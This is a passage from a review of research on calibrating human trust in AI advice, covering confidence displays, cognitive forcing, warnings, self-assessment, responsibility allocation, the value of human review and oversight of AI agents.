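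Other experiments with highlighting and graphics have also had mixed results. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), highlighting uncertain parts of a language model's advice changed reliance less than either of two other aids, and it worsened people's opinion of the system. *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance* (2024) reports better results with ordinal displays, which sort uncertainty into ordered levels. In a college admissions forecasting task, these displays were more likely to lead people to use a model in line with its uncertainty. Benk and Sokol also cite a 2026 study by Ojewale and colleagues of visual cues in language-model advice, whose title begins *More is not better*.

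### A week with ranges and hedges

Most of these experiments last less than an hour, and participants have nothing of their own at stake. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) instead ran a seven-day trial with 51 people who drove or delivered for companies such as Uber and DoorDash. Participants used a scheduling tool that recommended working hours and estimated their earnings. Thirty-three completed all seven days.

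The researchers compared four versions. The basic one gave average earnings for each hour and for the week. The second replaced the weekly total with daily totals. The third gave a pessimistic and an optimistic figure alongside each average. The fourth also gave these ranges but used more cautious wording, describing what "a driver following this schedule" would earn instead of what "you" would earn.

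At the start, drivers who saw ranges trusted the tool more than those who saw the basic version (4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.3). Chen and colleagues had expected ranges to reduce trust by drawing attention to possible errors. Trust was 3.4 among drivers who saw both ranges and cautious wording. By the end of the week, trust no longer differed significantly between the versions.

In the researchers' statistical model, drivers with daily totals or cautious wording were about 27 percentage points more likely to keep using the tool the next day than drivers with the basic version, even though they didn't trust it more. The researchers counted anyone who missed the next day's survey as having stopped, so the difference partly reflects who stayed in the study.

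Interviews showed how people can misread an accurate range. Three of the four interviewed drivers who had seen ranges said they paid more attention to the optimistic figure than to the average. One of the three lost trust in the tool because he thought the pessimistic figure was too low. That figure was the 10th percentile, so about one driver in ten had earned even less, but he and another driver found it hard to believe that anyone would earn so little.

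These ranges showed how much earnings vary rather than how likely an AI was to be wrong. The estimates were averages of past earnings, and the researchers chose not to emphasise to drivers that the tool used AI. They measured how much drivers relied on the tool but didn't measure whether drivers relied on it on the right days. The study is therefore better evidence about how people interpret uncertainty than about whether seeing it helps them catch errors.

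### When the confidence score is misleading

Most people don't notice when an AI's confidence is too high or too low. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered before and after seeing the AI's answer and confidence. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. After ten practice photos without feedback, only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the mismatch.

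In a second experiment from *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust*, the researchers told another 126 people before practice whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Participants also learned the right answer after each practice photo and the AI's accuracy at the end. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but they used its advice hardly any better. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy people gained by seeing the AI's answers.

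| AI's average confidence | Gain without help | Gain with help |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 70% (calibrated) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| 80% (overconfident) | 7.2 | 8.0 |

Raising or lowering the AI's confidence score by ten points reduced the benefit people got from its advice by around 40%, although the AI was no less accurate. Every group saw a score, so the study cannot show whether a calibrated score is better than no score.

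The warning about overconfidence made people accept fewer wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones. This may be partly because the warning's example overstated the problem. It described an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Anyone who applied the example literally would have treated an answer given with 80% confidence as only 60% likely to be right.

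People who knew that an AI was underconfident trusted its predictions less than people who did not know (4.4 compared with 5.0), even though underconfidence meant that the AI was right more often than its confidence scores implied. They also did not follow its advice significantly more often. Li and colleagues found that trust in the confidence scores and trust in the predictions rose and fell together, so learning that the scores were faulty seems to have made people trust the predictions less too.

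Developers can make this correction themselves so that users don't have to. If about 70% of the answers an AI rates at 80% are correct, the screen can display 70% instead. Developers would need enough checked answers from the setting where people will use the AI, because a correction that suits easy questions would be too small for hard ones.

### When the user has no better answer

Even a calibrated score that people read correctly may not improve their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made each prediction from eight facts about the person, such as age and occupation, then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. Half also saw the AI's confidence, shown as how many times out of ten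 it was right about similar people.

Participants who saw the AI's confidence scores chose its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see them chose it about equally often at every confidence level. This was true even in a version where participants had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI before seeing its prediction. But the scores did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final decisions.

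The reason is probably that participants didn't know enough to improve on the AI's answers, even when it was unsure. On average, they were right 65% of the time alone, compared with 75% for the AI, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. The cases it was unsure about were usually hard for people too, so participants who saw a low confidence score had good reason to doubt the AI but no better answer of their own. When the score was high, following the AI was a good idea, but most people already agreed with it.

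Suppose the radiologist's program is right about 55 of the 100 scans it marks as uncertain. If she would be right about 50 of them on her own, always overriding the program loses 5 correct decisions, but if she would be right about 65, it gains 10. Whether the warning helps or harms her therefore depends on how accurate she is on those scans.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by withholding one fact, marital status, from the AI. Withholding it made no detectable difference, perhaps because the AI's accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest improvement, with nine people in each of eight conditions.

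Steyvers and colleagues found the same obstacle with language models. Participants who answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5's help were right 51% of the time, and the model alone was right 52% of the time. When people rejected the model's answer, their own choice was right 33% of the time, while the rejected answer was right 39% of the time. Wording the model's answers to match its confidence helped people recognise doubtful ones but did not make their own answers more accurate.

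The periscope experiment by Carter and colleagues was more successful because the system's voice rose on exactly the part of its advice that was wrong, so students only had to reject that part. Few real systems could give such a signal, since an AI that could identify all its errors could withhold or correct them instead.

A less exact warning can still be useful if the person can get more information or help. The radiologist may be no better than the program at reading blurred scans, but she can order a second scan or ask a colleague, and a confidence score can help her decide which patients need this most. Khaitan and colleagues' results show that even a badly calibrated score could help with such a choice. A mathematician with time to try the model on only 17 of the 87 problems would get about two solutions by picking problems at random, and four by picking those the model had rated highest.

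## Do experience, training and forced reflection improve reliance?

Making people think harder before they accept an AI's advice usually leads them to accept less wrong advice, but often they also accept less correct advice, so their decisions barely improve. Warnings and training have had similarly mixed results, and few researchers have followed users long enough to see whether a benefit lasts.

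Raees and Papangelis sorted the aids and circumstances in their 22 experiments by their effect on appropriate reliance.

| Effect | Aid or circumstance | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | Cognitive forcing (making people think before they accept advice) | 1 |
| Improved | Explanations in the form of a logical deduction | 1 |
| Improved | Second opinions | 2 |
| Improved | Changes to the effort of checking | 1 |
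| Worsened | Harder tasks | 2 |
| Worsened | A poor impression of the AI | 1 |
| Worsened | Self-assessment | 1 |
| Worsened | Knowledge of the subject | 1 |
| No effect | Explanations based on similar examples | 3 |
| No effect | Explanations based on features of the case | 2 |
| No effect | Showing the AI's uncertainty | 1 |

No entry rests on more than three studies, and most rest on one. Some entries, such as harder tasks, are circumstances a designer can't choose. The "self-assessment" entry comes from an experiment with mixed results, described below. The table therefore shows what researchers have tried, but it is a weak basis for choosing an aid.

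### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing interrupts the habit of accepting advice without thinking about it. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021), it reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes the three methods used in that test: showing the AI's advice only when people ask for it, having people answer before they see the advice and then letting them revise, and making people wait for the advice. All three are easy to add to a radiologist's screen.

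People can over-rely on an AI less without getting better at judging its advice, since someone who ignored the AI completely would never over-rely on it. In the rearrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, answering first made people slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson tested whether further aids help people who have already answered once. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and asked them to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in the jars shown in two photos. Participants answered alone, saw advice written by GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose advice for the logic questions that was right about half the time.

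One group saw ordinary advice, and a second saw the same advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw uncertain words highlighted. A fourth saw an argument that pointed to an answer without stating it, so people had to work it out. The table gives results for logic questions where a participant's first answer differed from the advice. The *d′* values are calculated from the two rates.

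| Advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% | 0.26 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 0.36 |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 63% | 0.53 |

Leaving out the answer made people reject more wrong advice, and so did highlighting. Both also seemed to make people reject more right advice, though that increase could be chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice (p = 0.04).

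That result is weak evidence for putting a disclaimer on every answer. The researchers made twelve such comparisons across both tasks, so one result at that level could easily arise by chance. No aid improved the balance on the jar task. Each person also saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

Leaving out the answer had the biggest drawbacks. On the jar task, the advice stopped before the last step of the calculation, and people had to finish it themselves. If any move towards the advice counts as reliance, they used 67% of the helpful advice, compared with 91% in the group with ordinary advice. They also took much longer. Some probably decided the calculation wasn't worth doing. People rated all three aids as less helpful than ordinary advice.

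Participants also had little sense of when they had chosen badly. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones. They got 36% of these questions right alone and 46% with advice. Always choosing the better of their own answer and the advice would have raised this to 62%.

### Warnings triggered by behaviour

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, designed a program that warns people only when their behaviour suggests misplaced trust, whereas a disclaimer appears whether or not the user needs it. They argue that misplaced trust can sustain itself because people change their minds about a system only when they see new evidence, and someone who always hands over the task never sees how they would have done on their own.

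Their definition of over-trust has two parts:

*the user believes the AI is better at the task than they are*, and *the user is actually better than the AI*

Under-trust is the reverse. The program can't observe beliefs, so it infers them from choices. If the user hands over a task, it assumes that they think the AI is better. It then applies this rule:

1. Flag a choice if the user hands the task to the AI when the user would be more likely to get it right.
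2. Show a warning if the latest choice is flagged and at least one of the two before it was too.

Okamura and Yamada tested the rule with a simulated drone that photographed roads. At each checkpoint, participants could inspect the photo for potholes themselves or use the drone's automatic inspection, which was faster. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in a storm. People who inspected photos themselves in the storm were right about 86% of the time. A gauge on the screen always showed the automatic inspection's current reliability.

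Despite the gauge, the thunder and the dark photos, participants who got no warnings still left 78% of the later storm inspections to the drone. Participants who saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea" used the automatic inspection only 37% of the time. A red triangle, a falling tone and a cartoon drone with expressive eyes had smaller effects, and none of them differed reliably from no warning. The researchers suggest the written message worked best because it referred to the choice itself.

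The message had less effect on performance. In the storm, people who saw it got 72% of inspections right, compared with 60% for people who saw no warning, but accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups. The group with the message was significantly better at telling roads with potholes from roads without. The analysis covers only 116 of the 194 participants, because the other 78 steered the drone off its route and ran out of time.

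The rule also needs information that few real systems have. In the experiment, the researchers set the drone's accuracy and designed the photos so that people would do better in the storm. A hospital would have to measure how often the program and the radiologist were each right on each kind of scan. With that information, it could give the radiologist sole charge of the scans she reads better, although a warning would leave the decision with her.

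In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) tried a related approach, in which an image classifier displays a request for help when its confidence is low. In the first version, the threshold started at 50%, fell by five points whenever the person declined a request, and rose by five whenever they stepped in without one. Participants worked with two classifiers, both right 80% of the time. One took its confidence from the probability it gave its chosen label, and the other from a second network trained to predict whether the label was right.

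People trusted the second classifier about 34% more in the first round, and teams performed about 5% better with it across the study. Because the two classifiers were equally accurate, the better-timed requests probably explain the difference. Trusting an equally accurate system more isn't in itself better calibration, but a user can more safely leave the remaining images to a system that flags its likely mistakes. Each of the two rounds had only eight participants.

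### Describing strengths and weaknesses in advance

Developers can also tell people where an AI does well and badly before they misplace their trust. He and colleagues cite an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a short lesson taught people that a model might perform differently on different kinds of data. Afterwards, they relied on it less for cases unlike those it had learned from. A similar lesson could teach radiologists that a model may perform differently on scans from a new machine.

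Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, put such information next to each prediction. Their AI predicted whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year and was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, on the AI's mistakes. It sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, so the screen could show how accurate the AI was for "similar individuals".

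The 272 participants made 10 practice predictions and 40 that counted, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

| What participants saw | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI was 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |

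Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI, by about two more correct answers out of 40. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so differences between participants may explain part of the gain.

The AI was wrong on eight of the 40 cases. The researchers chose these so that the AI's confidence and its accuracy for similar people were both low in four cases and both misleadingly high in the other four. Participants paid attention to these figures. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw either figure followed fewer of the wrong predictions when the figures were low, but more when they were high.

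Behzad and colleagues conclude that information about similar people helped users calibrate their trust slightly better than confidence did, but the difference was not significant, and the group that saw confidence made slightly more correct decisions. The decision tree was only 66% accurate at predicting when the AI would be wrong. Briefings of this kind may work better where developers know an AI's weak points more precisely.

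### Misjudging one's own ability

Whether to follow advice depends on who is more likely to be right. A radiologist who knows exactly how accurate her program is can still rely on it too much or too little if she misjudges her own accuracy.

Suppose the program is right on 80% of scans and she is right on 70%, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The program alone is right on 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of scans, and she alone is right on 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%, so the program is right in 24 out of 38 disagreements, or 63%. If she believes she is right on 90% of scans, the same calculation gives 8% and 18%, and she will expect the program to be right in only 31% of disagreements. With no other clues, she would always keep her own answer and get 70% of scans right, when always following the program would give her 80%.

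He et al. looked for this pattern in 249 people who answered logic questions with an AI that was right two-thirds of the time. Participants answered each question before and after seeing its advice. After six questions, they estimated how many of their final answers were right.

| Estimate of own score | Right final answers | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Accurate | 61% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
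| Too high | 45% | 0.27 | 0.27 |

People who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer less often, and He and colleagues conclude that inflated self-assessment causes under-reliance. Their data only partly support this explanation. If these people trusted themselves too much, they should have kept their correct answers when the AI was wrong, but they also had the lowest RSR.

The way the researchers formed the groups could produce much of the pattern. Someone who rejects good advice gets a lower score, and a lower score makes any given estimate of it more likely to be too high. Under-reliance could therefore cause overestimation, as well as result from it.

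Half of the participants then worked through a four-question tutorial, which explained why any wrong answer they chose was wrong and another was right. Among tutorial participants who had misjudged their scores, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. On a second set of six questions, those who had overestimated themselves answered 51% correctly, up from 46%, a change small enough to be chance. Those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%.

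The researchers suggest that the tutorial made the second group feel superior to the AI. A simpler explanation is that scores on six questions depend partly on luck, so people who score unusually high or low tend to return to their usual level next time, with or without a tutorial. People selected because they have just misjudged their own performance also tend to misjudge it less the next time. The before-and-after comparison included only people who had the tutorial, so it can't rule this explanation out. When the researchers compared everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who hadn't, they found no significant effect on the second set.

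*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies of self-confidence calibration, meaning how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. The first examined how calibration relates to reliance, the second compared three methods of improving calibration, and the third added it to decisions made with an AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on self-assessment, reports that better-calibrated self-confidence led to more rational reliance and better joint results. Calibration is therefore a promising aid, though Ma and colleagues also found limitations when they added it to AI-assisted decisions.

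Using an AI can distort people's view of their own ability. Koch describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, on law school admission questions. In the first, people with a language model scored about 3 points higher than a comparison norm but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), an experiment Koch also summarises, people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence an AI displayed, and stayed there after the AI was removed. A radiologist who works with an overconfident program might therefore become too confident in both the program and her own judgement.

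### Learning from the AI's mistakes

Experience should correct misplaced trust if people see an AI fail and adjust how much they rely on it. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Other experiments, however, have found that people keep relying on an AI after it fails.

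*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) is a review of evidence on this second pattern. It covers six experiments and surveys on AI advice in risky or uncertain situations, selected from a search of one database in November 2025. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately introduced errors and measured what people did next. In that study, trust ratings fell modestly, and reliance fell less. None of the six used a formal calibration analysis to compare people's expectations with the AI's performance.

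Six studies from one search are too few to establish how people usually react, and they show how rarely researchers have looked. Fike and colleagues suggest that users may blame a failure on passing circumstances, such as a poor photo, and see no reason to change. They also cite research indicating that people regain trust differently from how they first form it. An apology or explanation may restore trust after a failure, but that would make calibration worse if the fault remains.

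Even people willing to adjust may see too few errors to learn from. If 95% of the marks made by the radiologist's program are correct, she has a 36% chance of seeing no mistakes in 20 marks (0.95^20). Learning which scans the program misreads is harder still. If one scan in ten is blurred and the program reads 60% of those correctly, she can expect four errors on blurred scans in every 100 scans. If she learns the true diagnosis for only one scan in five, she will probably find out about at most one of those four errors.

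Feedback in a hospital is also late and selective. A biopsy may show within days that one of the program's marks was wrong, but a tumour that both the radiologist and the program missed may not be found for months, if ever. By then she may not remember the scan, and an update may have changed the program. She will learn mostly about the marks she acted on and little about those she rejected.

This account is supported by Jones and colleagues, whose participants learned to resist a consistently wrong model only when they got feedback. It also fits the skin-lesion experiment, where participants got no feedback and did not improve. Raees and Papangelis note that most research still measures reliance in one-off interactions, so little is known about how it develops over weeks of use.

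Experience with an AI can weaken the skills people need to check it. Koch describes a field experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave 994 students access to two tutoring programs built on GPT-4. Students with the basic version did 48% better while they could use it, but 17% worse than other students after they lost access. A second version, designed to protect learning, largely avoided this later decline. The experiment measured schoolwork, not reliance, but someone who can no longer solve a problem alone will find it harder to notice a wrong solution.

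### Making someone responsible

Hospitals can also change how closely doctors consider advice by changing who is held responsible for mistakes. Liu and Wu tested this in a randomized experiment, reported in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (July 2026). Their analysis covers 96 licensed physicians in China, 24 in each of four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons and could revise their own diagnosis if the two differed.

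Three of the four groups read a statement about how responsibility was divided between doctors and the AI's developers, and saw reminders during the cases. The first group read that doctors were fully responsible, and the second that doctors and developers shared responsibility equally. The third had what Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility, with reminders of accountability that appeared when the doctor and the AI disagreed. The fourth group saw no such statement.

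| Responsibility | Right final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Holding doctors fully responsible made no clear difference. Sharing responsibility equally significantly widened the gap between confidence and accuracy, and may have lowered accuracy too (p = 0.07). Dynamic responsibility narrowed the gap and raised accuracy. The groups had been about equally accurate before they saw the advice.

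Doctors in the equal and dynamic groups revised their diagnoses at similar rates, and more often than doctors in the other groups. The dynamic group's better results therefore seem to come from revising in the right cases. Liu and Wu did not report separate revision rates for right and wrong advice, which would have tested this directly.

They suggest that sharing responsibility made doctors less careful, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. The reminders may have worked just by prompting doctors to look again when there was a disagreement, in which case a message that didn't mention responsibility might work as well.

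The confidence gap of 0.040 is also surprisingly small. A doctor who correctly expects to be right 70% of the time will miss that figure by an average of about 0.11 over ten cases through chance alone. To get much closer, doctors would have to know which of their diagnoses were right. The result needs repeating with more cases per doctor, and over a longer period because Liu and Wu expect that doctors might start to ignore the reminders.

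## When is trust calibration the wrong goal?

Trust calibration is a poor goal when a decision has no right answer to check the AI against, or when the AI is so accurate that people's corrections do more harm than good. It is also hard to apply when an AI carries out a long task instead of giving one piece of advice.

### Decisions without a known right answer

Benk and Sokol describe a hiker who reaches a fork in heavy fog as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The tool is right about the distance, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. By the usual definition, the hiker relied on the tool appropriately because the hiker followed correct advice, but few people would call the decision a success.

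Benk and Sokol argue that calibration rests on assumptions that many real decisions don't meet:

- Someone knows the right answer or can find it out.
- The standard for judging the AI stays the same while the person uses it.
- The goals, options and possible consequences are already settled.

Decision theorists call a problem a *small world* if its options and outcomes are known, and a *large world* if they are known only partly or cannot be known. Deciding whether the radiologist's faint shadow is a tumour is close to a small-world problem, since a biopsy can confirm it or rule it out. If it is a slow-growing tumour and the patient is 85, whether to operate is a large-world problem, because nobody will see how he would have fared under the other choice. An AI that stresses survival rates might change how he weighs a longer life against months of recovery, and so change the standard by which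 he judges its advice. If it compares only surgery and radiotherapy, it leaves out waiting six months and scanning again.

Following an AI is also only one way to handle uncertainty. Benk and Sokol draw on a list of strategies by Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit, which includes following a rule set in advance, taking a small reversible step and delegating the choice to someone else. Taking an AI's advice is a form of delegating. Calibration can help the hiker judge whether the tool is reliable enough to delegate to, but not whether to delegate at all, wait for the fog to clear or turn back. Benk and Sokol want AI to help people choose a strategy and work out their goals and options, as well as pick among options.

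Benk and Sokol disagree that calibration only needs a better formal account, such as the ideal reasoner that Guo and colleagues use as a benchmark. They argue that such a benchmark assumes the options and the value of each outcome are known, so it applies only after someone has worked these out, which is the hard part of the decision. They welcome Hullman and colleagues' finding that many experiments leave the decision poorly defined. But they reject the view that studies without defined payoffs can only describe behaviour, because researchers then couldn't judge the decisions that interest Benk and Sokol most.

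The hiking example only partly supports Benk and Sokol's case. Lee and See's idea of specificity covers part of it, since a hiker with well-calibrated trust would trust the tool about distance but not about safety. But to use that knowledge, the hiker must realise that shelter matters more than distance, which no accuracy figure for the tool would show. Benk and Sokol also concede that it is hard to judge a decision by how people made it when the outcome is bad.

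Calibration still applies to the factual parts of a large-world decision. The 85-year-old's doctors can check how often an AI is right about whether a shadow is a tumour, or how well it predicts survival after surgery, but they cannot check in the same way whether the AI is right that he should have the operation.

### Testing advice that nobody can check

In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) offer a partial substitute for a known right answer. They test how far a language model's recommendation holds up when the question changes, and use the result to estimate its *epistemic warrant*, the range of circumstances in which there is support for relying on it. The table applies their four tests to a model's recommendation to a hiker who asks whether to go left or right.

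| Test | Change to the hiker's question | Rating if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | None | No warrant |
| Rewording | Name the right path first | No warrant |
| Narrower case | Add that a thunderstorm is approaching | Conditional warrant |
| Broader or related case | Ask about a similar fork on another mountain | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that passes all four tests has strong warrant. If the model switched to the right path when a storm was added to the question, its original advice would have only conditional warrant. The hiker would then know that the advice depended on the weather, which a confidence score would not show. A second language model writes the altered questions, so the hiker would not have to think of asking about a storm.

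Vardi and Sedoc checked the ratings against 40 questions for which experts had assigned or confirmed one of the four categories. For all six models tested, the average rating never fell from one category to the next, and the upward trend was statistically significant for five. On another 100 questions, people agreed with one another more when the model's recommendation had a higher rating. This pattern held for all seven models tested and was significant for six.

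However, agreement does not show that advice is good. A model with a steady bias against one kind of job applicant could pass every test, and people who share the bias would agree with it. Vardi and Sedoc tested only choices between two given options, so their method would not prompt the hiker to consider turning back.

### When corrections make decisions worse

Suppose an AI is right in 98 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A user corrects one of its two errors but wrongly overrides four of its right answers. Accuracy falls from 98% to 95%.

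This user is fairly good at telling right answers from wrong ones. They reject 50% of wrong answers and only about 4% of right ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.7, compared with 0.97 for User A in the earlier example. But right answers outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so four of the user's five overrides are mistakes. Overriding would help only if the user rejected wrong answers at more than 49 times the rate for right ones, and the actual ratio is about 12.

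The same skill would be valuable with a weaker AI.

| AI's accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers overridden | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 of 20 | 3.3 of 80 | 86.7% |
| 90% | 5 of 10 | 3.7 of 90 | 91.3% |
| 98% | 1 of 2 | 4 of 98 | 95.0% |

This user's review lowers accuracy once the AI is right more than about 92% of the time. The real threshold may be lower, because the errors a better AI still makes are probably harder to spot.

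Someone who accepted all 100 answers would get 98 right, yet would have an over-reliance rate of 100% and an RSR of 0. A hospital that trained its staff to improve those scores could make their decisions worse. Users need to know how often their doubts about the AI are correct. If they knew that the AI is right in 80% of the cases where they want to override it, they would keep its answers, though people who overrate their own ability may find this hard to accept.

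AI already outperforms physicians by a wide margin in some tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes the method. The AI or physician asks questions and orders medical tests until ready to give a diagnosis, while a separate language model supplies the findings.

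| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians without it |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from a medical journal | 83% | 36% (22% without reference materials) |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

If the AI's and the physicians' errors were unrelated, only the AI would be right in 53% of the complex cases (0.83 × 0.64), and only the physician in 6% (0.17 × 0.36). When exactly one of them was right, it would therefore be the AI about nine times in ten on the complex cases and about eight times in ten on the emergency cases. If both tended to fail on the same cases, the AI's share would be higher.

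These results don't justify removing physicians from diagnosis. As EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, the comparison used individual physicians instead of specialist teams, and simulated cases cannot show how patients would fare. The physicians also worked without the AI, so the results don't show how often they would have corrected its errors or overridden its right answers. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston that will compare the system's assessments of real patients with physicians' independent ones.

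### What human review is for

Accuracy counts every error equally, but some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose the AI in the 98% example reads scans, and the radiologist's five overrides all add a biopsy the AI had not recommended. One biopsy finds a tumour that the AI missed, and four find nothing. Accuracy has fallen to 95%, but a hospital might accept five biopsies to find one tumour. If her five overrides instead cancelled biopsies, accuracy would also be 95%, but she would spare one patient an unnecessary procedure and miss four tumours.

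Review is worth having when

errors caught × harm of each error > right answers overridden × harm of each override + cost of the review

In the example, review is justified only if a missed tumour does more harm than four unnecessary biopsies and the radiologist's time combined. The rarer the AI's errors are, the more harmful each one must be to justify review. If the AI were right in 998 of 1,000 cases and the radiologist's skill stayed the same, she would catch one error and override about 41 correct answers. A hospital could also limit review to the kind of override that helps, by letting her add biopsies but requiring a second opinion before she cancels one.

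Another reason for review is that people may have information the AI lacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better-calibrated trust may improve joint decisions only when a person's knowledge makes up for the AI's errors. A radiologist who knows that the patient injured a rib last year may recognise a harmless scar that the AI marks as a tumour. She would add more by checking whether such information changes the interpretation of a scan than by reading every scan from scratch.

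People may also have to approve decisions that they can't make more accurate. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* that an AI cannot bear responsibility, so people should set its goals, weigh competing values and sign off on consequential decisions. They recommend explicit thresholds for when a person should override the AI. Their argument for human responsibility is strongest for choices about values, such as whether the 85-year-old should have surgery. It is weaker for factual questions that the AI answers better than the person signing off, because that person becomes answerable for errors but doesn't make them less likely.

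### Agents and long answers

An AI agent plans and carries out a task in many steps. A coding agent might edit a dozen files, run tests and report that it has finished, so the user must judge a large piece of work instead of one recommendation. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, a 50-step task has only a 36% chance of containing no errors (0.98^50). A user who trusts the finished work as much as a single step would greatly overtrust it, unless the agent found and fixed most of its own mistakes.

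*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) defends the usual experiments by arguing that even long collaborations consist of decisions to accept or reject particular contributions. That is often true, as when a developer decides whether to merge an agent's code. But reviewers also locate and define errors, which is the focus of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). The paper notes that they supply preferences and context the agent lacks as well. A record of acceptances and rejections would miss most of this work.

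Researchers have begun to study trust in agents directly. Benk and Sokol cite one such paper, by Möhle and colleagues (2026), on how agentic support affects trust calibration. Other 2026 studies show where the older ideas still apply.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent's code was correct, failed the automatic checks, or contained a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some saw the evidence and misread it.

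Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish how closely people feel they are overseeing an agent, what they do to check it, and whether their checks can find the problem. Judged only by how many checks they made, many of these participants would have seemed careful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes similar shortcuts among experienced developers, who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume code that passes its tests is correct.

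When an agent's work ends in a single answer, the standard measures still apply. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared physicians' judgements of agentic and non-agentic versions of OpenAI's o3 model. With the agentic version, physicians relied on wrong output in 49 cases and rejected correct output in 5. With the non-agentic version, the figures were 67 and 37. The reported rates imply about 314 judgements of each version, so the physicians' combined error rate was about 17% with the agentic version and 33% with the non-agentic one. The rates also imply that the versions differed in accuracy, so better judgement by the physicians may not explain the whole improvement.

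When agents act on their own, people also care whether they can undo the result. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five tasks. They trusted it most when it only made a recommendation, which they could ignore. When it handled email, their desire to approve its actions was much stronger than their trust in it, which the paper attributes to the risk of irreversible actions. A student who trusts an agent to write a good email may still reasonably want to read it before the agent sends it. The sample was small, and the study did not test whether approving actions helped students catch mistakes.

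Calibrating trust in an agent is most useful when someone has to decide whether to let it continue, and for kinds of task on which its results have been measured. A single overall level of trust is too coarse to guide decisions in either case.

### When the model changes

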